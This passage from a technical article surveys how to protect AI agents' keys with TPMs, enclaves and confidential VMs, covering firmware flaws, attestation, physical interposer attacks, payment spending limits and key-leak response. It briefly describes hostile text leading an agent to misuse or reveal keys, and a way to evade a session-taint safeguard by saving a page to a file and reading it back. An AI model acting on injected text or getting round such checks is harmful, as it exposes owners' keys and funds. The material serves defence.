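| CSME fuse secrets | None | Encrypted secrets from Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips, which the next key can decrypt |
| Fuse Encryption Key | Each generation | The plain key for Apollo Lake and for Gemini Lake |
| SGX Fuse Key0 and Fuse Key1 | None | Encrypted keys from a Gemini Lake chip, which the next key can decrypt |
| SGX Global Wrapping Key | All chips made to the same pattern | The plain key for Gemini Lake |
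| SGX and TDX keys of Xeon servers | None, for the keys unique to a chip | Nothing |

An attacker who has the wrapping key still needs a Gemini Lake chip's own encrypted fuse keys to unlock that chip. But one unlocked chip is enough to forge evidence if the verifier accepts SGX evidence from any Gemini Lake chip.

Intel has responded in much the same way each time. Intel (2024) pointed out that the first SGX keys were encrypted and that the attack relied on old flaws, some from 2017, which it had already fixed. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) adds that the researchers had physical access to machines with outdated firmware, and that the machines' makers had skipped recommended end-of-manufacturing steps. Intel considers correctly configured, updated machines safe.

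Intel (2026) says the wrapping-key problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, sold as Pentium Silver and as Celeron J and N processors, and confirms that TDX isn't affected. Positive Technologies counters that the flaw that exposed the Fuse Encryption Key is in the hardware, so only new chips can remove it.

Intel's reply should reassure someone who keeps an agent's login key in the firmware TPM of an updated mini PC, because a thief would still need a way to reach the encrypted secrets. It offers much less reassurance to a verifier, because an attacker who wants to forge evidence can choose the machine and would buy an old one without the fixes.

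Intel has since changed its attestation service's entry for one group of these processors to refer to an updated security advisory. Intel calls the change informational, so a verifier may need its own rule to reject these processors. That should inconvenience few people, since they are discontinued consumer chips.

Positive Technologies also warns against keeping BitLocker keys in Intel's firmware TPM, because a debugging module that Intel doesn't distribute could have access to the fuse secrets. The researchers inferred this from the design without having seen the module, and it isn't evidence that anyone has used the module to get those secrets.

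### How a patch reaches the evidence

A fix for processor firmware helps a verifier only if a vulnerable machine can't pretend to have it. Both Intel and AMD solve this by making keys depend on version numbers, as AMD does with the VCEK. In simplified form:

**key for version v = KDF(chip's secret, v)**

When the maker fixes a flaw, it raises the version number and certifies the new keys, and the verifier then raises the minimum version it accepts. SEV-SNP also has this recovery process, although *SGX.fail* presents it as unique to SGX.

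AMD lists 0x1D (29 in decimal) as the lowest firmware version that fixes Fabricked on EPYC 7003 servers. A server on version 28 can still forge a measurement, but it can't sign with the key for version 29, so a verifier that requires 29 rejects it. The minimum for the EPYC 8004 series is 28, so the verifier needs a separate minimum for each processor family.

Boot firmware has no comparable key. The new values in PCR 0 and PCR 7 identify a patched PC as long as its measurements are accurate, but a flaw like LogoFAIL can let attackers falsify anything the machine measures after their code starts. The machine's first measurements, taken before that code runs, are therefore the most reliable sign that it has the fix.

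An updated server can also lose its protection. In February, AMD (2026) reported a flaw, CVE-2025-52536, that could let an administrator return the security processor to older SEV firmware. A verifier should therefore check the firmware version each time it releases a secret, not only when the server first joins.

Version numbers are less useful if an attacker can run code on the security processor, which handles the signing keys. In May, AMD (2026) fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-61972, that might have allowed an administrator to do this. Raising the minimum version would make a stolen key for the old version useless, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had copied the chip's underlying secret, because they could use it to calculate the key for every later version.

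| What the attacker has | After the update |
|---|---|
| A way to exploit the old firmware | The verifier can reject machines that still run it |
| The attestation key for the old version | The verifier can reject that key |
| The chip's underlying secret | The attacker can calculate the new keys, so the maker has to revoke the chip |
| A flaw in read-only code | The machine may still be vulnerable, and only new hardware removes the flaw |
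| The agent's login key or password | It still works until the owner replaces it |

Read-only code is a problem because it runs before any update can take effect. For example, CVE-2019-0090 is a hardware flaw that exposed secrets in Intel's CSME during start-up. Intel's fixes make it harder to exploit, but Positive Technologies reports that only newer platforms remove it. The maker can still tell verifiers to reject the affected chips, but this cuts off the customers who own them.

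Verifiers can also enforce a fix too late. In August 2022, Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed SGX data, but it didn't plan to enforce the patch through attestation until March or April 2023. In the meantime, researchers used the flaw to extract the master key of Secret, the blockchain network that the TEE.fail team later attacked through the memory wires. Patching the processors afterwards couldn't protect old transactions, because they were public in encrypted form and anyone with the key could decrypt them.

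After a serious leak, an agent's owner should therefore install the update first and then replace the agent's keys.

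## Choosing the hardware and limiting the damage of a stolen key

No hardware protects an agent's key from everyone, so the choice depends on who is likely to attack. The table compares five places to keep a key. An operator-run enclave, such as an AWS Nitro Enclave, gets both its isolation and its evidence from the company that runs it. "Misuse" means the attacker can obtain signatures but can't copy the key.

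| Where the key is | Hostile text that the agent reads | Malware in the agent's user account | Administrator or host | Someone who can open the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | Misuse, or the agent reveals the key | Copies it | Copies it | Copies it, unless the disk is encrypted |
| TPM or phone security chip | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, unless the chip has a flaw | Usually hard, but some firmware TPMs give up every key |
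| SGX enclave | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, unless the processor has a flaw | Can extract it with an interposer |
| Confidential virtual machine | Misuse, or the agent reveals a key it can read | Copies it, if the malware is inside the machine | Kept out, unless the processor has a flaw | Can extract it with an interposer |
| Operator-run enclave | Misuse | Misuse | The customer's staff can misuse it; the operator could copy it | Depends on the operator's guards |

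A confidential virtual machine protects a key from the host, but not from a malicious package that the agent installs, because the package runs inside the same protected memory. The owner can avoid this by moving the signing program to a second virtual machine or an enclave.

The owner also has to trust the cloud company not to attack the server physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as untrusted.

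### Four assurance levels

A service that receives logins from many kinds of hardware can't easily judge each maker's evidence. Ganesan therefore proposes that agents present one of four assurance levels:

- **AL0:** The key is in software.
- **AL1:** The operating system's key store holds the key without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity issued by its cloud.
- **AL2:** Dedicated hardware such as a TPM holds the key, but nothing isolates the agent from other software on the machine.
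- **AL3:** A TEE holds the key and isolates the agent's code, and the evidence includes a measurement of the agent runtime.

A code-hosting site could then require AL2 and human approval for publishing, whatever hardware the agent uses.

The ranking makes sense against malware and hosts that attack through software, but physical attacks, which Ganesan leaves out of scope, can reverse it. Suppose one agent signs in at AL2 from an office laptop with a separate TPM chip, and another signs in at AL3 from a TDX server that a stranger rents out cheaply. The second agent's key is easier to steal despite its higher level, because the server's owner can attach a $159 interposer and read the agent's memory. Copying a key out of a security chip is usually harder. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists physical possession, specialized equipment and knowledge of the accounts to target as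 requirements for exploiting the Infineon flaw behind EUCLEAK.

The levels also group together hardware with very different weaknesses. AL2 covers both separate TPM chips and the AMD firmware TPMs whose secrets *faulTPM* extracted. AL3 covers Nitro, which, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, doesn't encrypt memory.

A service should therefore also ask who owns the machine and whether its exact hardware and firmware are acceptable. These details make a machine easier to track, which is one reason Ganesan would send only the level. The company that runs the agents could have its own verifier check the details and pass on only the level and a yes or no for each question.

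### Three cases

These recommendations apply the comparison to three common situations:

| | Coding agent on a developer's laptop | Cloud agent with a payment key | Agent on a stranger's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | Hostile text, and malware in the developer's account | Dishonest sellers, and intruders in the agent runtime | The server's owner |
| Hardware | The laptop's TPM or security chip, behind a program that checks requests | An enclave or second virtual machine at a known cloud, separate from the agent | A TEE, but with no lasting secret in it |
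| Key's lifetime | One working day | One task | One task |
| Limit | Named repositories, a quota of signatures, and approval to publish | Named payees, a total and a deadline, with approval for anything more | No payments, and no access to private data |
| Remaining risk | Misuse of the named repositories, and malware with administrator rights | Bad purchases within the limit, and the company that holds the key | The owner can read the work and falsify the result |

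On a laptop, a signing quota limits how much an attacker can do before the developer notices. Sambrook and Sovio allowed 15 signatures in a 300-second session, and all 20 of their attempts to exceed the quota failed. A key that expires each evening also limits the damage if someone steals the laptop on a Friday night.

Sambrook and Sovio's software also marks a session as soon as the agent fetches a web page. From then on, a person has to approve every signature, and the agent can't remove the mark. But the mark doesn't follow text into files, so an agent could save a hostile page and read it back in a new, unmarked session. The prototype prevents this by giving the agent no tool for writing files. A coding agent has to write files, so the developer would need software that also marks files, or would have to approve everything the agent publishes.

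**The payment key.** Many agents pay with USDC, a digital token worth about one dollar, and a completed transfer is hard to reverse. Privy's *agentcore payments* says that Amazon's payment service for agents gives each session a maximum spend and an expiry time, and that the service itself retrieves the signing key. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) adds that the service logs every transaction. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes wallets that have similar caps and keep the keys in Coinbase's own infrastructure.

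These caps can stop a hijacked agent from overspending if it can't open new sessions. They don't stop a thief who copies the key, because the thief can sign payments without going through the service.

A smart account can enforce the limit even then. It is a blockchain account controlled by a program that checks each payment before the money moves. In an example from *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the owner keeps the master key and gives the agent a temporary one. The program checks each payment's recipient, amount, frequency and expiry date, which caps the loss at 10 USDC per interval. If the interval were a day and nobody noticed for 30 days, the loss could still reach 300 USDC. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting limits as close to the wallet as possible, so they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

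A payment can appear to respect the limit and still authorize more than the owner intended. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $25 on a coffee subscription by Friday. The wallet signs a "permit" with the right merchant, amount and deadline. But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Submitting it creates an allowance with no expiry date, so someone who steals the merchant's key a month later can send the 25 USDC to any address.

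To prevent this, the signed message has to fix who receives the money, the total and when the transfer itself can happen. You and colleagues built a checker called Closure that works out every transfer a signature could allow. They tested it on 2,130 generated messages, of which 1,680 allowed a forbidden transfer:

- 265 of the faulty messages passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry date and a list of approved addresses.
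- 840 passed a simulation of the intended payment.
- Closure rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450.

You and colleagues wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so the perfect score may not carry over to other contracts. However, they also added an automated search that combined operations. Some of the faulty messages were pairs of payments that exceeded the limit only when added together. An agent could create such a pair by retrying a payment it had wrongly treated as failed.

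Keeping only enough money in the account for the current task limits the loss even if the checker has a bug.

*TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Until one exists, an agent on a stranger's server should hold only what its owner can accept losing. It can work on public data and send its results to a service elsewhere, which holds the signing key and treats the results as untrusted.

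If an agent needs private data, its owner should choose a host that can prove who controls the machine. Besides Intel's ownership endorsements, *TEE Anchor* describes a signing key that AMD certifies for registered cloud providers, so SEV-SNP evidence can show which cloud produced it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead ties a virtual machine's evidence to a TPM in the same server. Fetching the TPM's quote takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, while *TEE Anchor*'s own certificate check takes less than 10.

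Blockchain networks that let strangers contribute servers have faced the same choice. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 interposer attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret, for example, lets servers on Azure join without manual approval but requires other servers to be on an approved list or win a vote.

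### Using more than one operator

An owner can also give the same task to several operators and compare their results, so one honest operator is enough to expose a false answer. But if each operator needs the same secret to do the work, any dishonest operator can leak it.

Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others:

| Operators | Chance that all are dishonest, so no honest result exposes a false one | Chance that at least one can leak the secret |
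|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40.1% |

Real operators aren't fully independent, because one processor flaw or court order can affect several of them. Comparing their outputs also works best for tasks with one right answer, since two untampered runs of a language model can produce different text.

Splitting the key avoids having to give every operator the whole secret. With a two-of-three scheme, each operator holds a share, and any two can jointly produce a signature without assembling the key on either machine. A thief then needs two shares. With the same 5% figure, the chance that at least two of the three operators are dishonest is:

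**3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%**

The shares should be on hardware from different makers, so that a flaw like Mior in AMD's processors exposes only one of them. Putting them in different countries also helps if one government orders an operator to hand over its share. Each operator has to check each request against the agent's limits before signing, or a hijacked agent could get a signature by asking two of them.

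This protects the key but not the agent's conversation or the model's memory. Operators could in principle run the whole model on split data, a method called secure multi-party computation. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of such cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times, which is impractical for interactive use of large models.

### Making a copied key less useful

The loss from a stolen key depends on how much it permits and how long it works:

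**largest loss = limit per period × number of periods until the key expires or someone revokes it**

Using a separate key for each service and task limits the damage from a stolen key. In Ganesan's design, a cloud agent's key lasts for one task, so a thief who copies it after the owner has retired it cannot use it. The person's own passkey, which authorizes the agent, lasts much longer and needs better protection.

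A counter can reveal that someone has copied a key. In Ganesan's design, every login includes a number that must be higher than the last one the service received. Suppose an agent has reached 41 when a thief copies its key and counter. The thief signs in with 42, and later the real agent also tries to sign in with 42. The repeated number shows that two copies exist, so the service revokes the key.

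The counter doesn't prevent the thief's first login or show which copy is genuine. If the thief waits until the agent has finished its work, there may be no later login to reveal the copy, so the key still needs an expiry date. The counter also doesn't detect malware that uses the original key on the agent's own machine.

Requiring human approval for serious actions also limits the damage. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype doesn't limit how many approval requests an attacker can trigger, but they plan to add a per-session cap.

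### What to do after a key leaks

A new key is no safer than the old one if the attacker still controls the machine that receives it, so securing that machine comes before issuing the key.

1. **Stop accepting the machine.** Verifiers should reject its evidence at once, including evidence that looks perfect. An organization that certifies its own machines, as in *TEE Anchor*, can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker to process a report.
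2. **Revoke the agent's keys and access tokens at every service.** Tokens issued before the leak may keep working after the login key stops, so the owner has to cancel them separately.
3. **Replace the keys.** The agent needs new ones on a patched machine, or on different hardware if no patch can fix the flaw.
4. **Re-encrypt what the old keys protected.** The owner should also change any passwords among that data, since the attacker may have old copies.
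5. **Review past signatures.** The review should start from the earliest date on which the theft could have happened, which may be long before anyone discovered it.

A thief can put any date on a forged signature, so the review needs records that the thief couldn't alter. In Ganesan's design, the program that controls the key records every request it signs or refuses. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, and services receive the latest hash with each login. If a service has a valid signature that doesn't appear in the records, someone has probably used a copy of the key.

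### Keystone's recall

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. In October 2026 it announced that it would destroy 18,835 unsold devices because an intruder had stolen the verification key, which the devices use to prove they are genuine. *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that Keystone's website shows a QR code containing an encrypted code. The device decrypts the code with the verification key and displays the result, which the owner types into the website. Anyone with the key can build a counterfeit that passes this check.

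The intruder got in through a flaw in a data monitoring tool that the website used. The wallets' own keys weren't involved, so owners of genuine devices didn't have to move their money. But the intruder also obtained 25,964 buyer records, including names and addresses, which someone could use to send buyers counterfeit wallets. Keystone hasn't reported any counterfeits or thefts.

The factory writes the verification key into memory that can't be rewritten, so a software update couldn't repair the unsold devices. Harrison (2026) reports in *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* that Keystone suspended shipping until it could build wallets with a new key.

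Keystone couldn't reject the old key either, because genuine devices already in use depend on it. It used delivery dates instead. Owners can trust a device that arrived before October 20, when Keystone discovered the intrusion, if it passes the check. Anyone whose device arrived later with the old key should ask Keystone to confirm that it is genuine. This cut-off is uncertain, because Keystone hasn't said when the intruder first gained access. Keystone also didn't disclose the theft of the key until October 26, so for six days buyers had no reason to doubt a device that passed the check.

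When many devices share one attestation key, a service can't use it to track a particular owner. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) gives this reason for using the same attestation key in every security key of a given model, and says makers typically change it after at least 100,000 units. It also warns that an attacker who recovers the shared key can build a fake device that services can't tell from a real one. Most TPMs and server processors have their own certified keys, so after a leak a verifier can reject only the affected machine.
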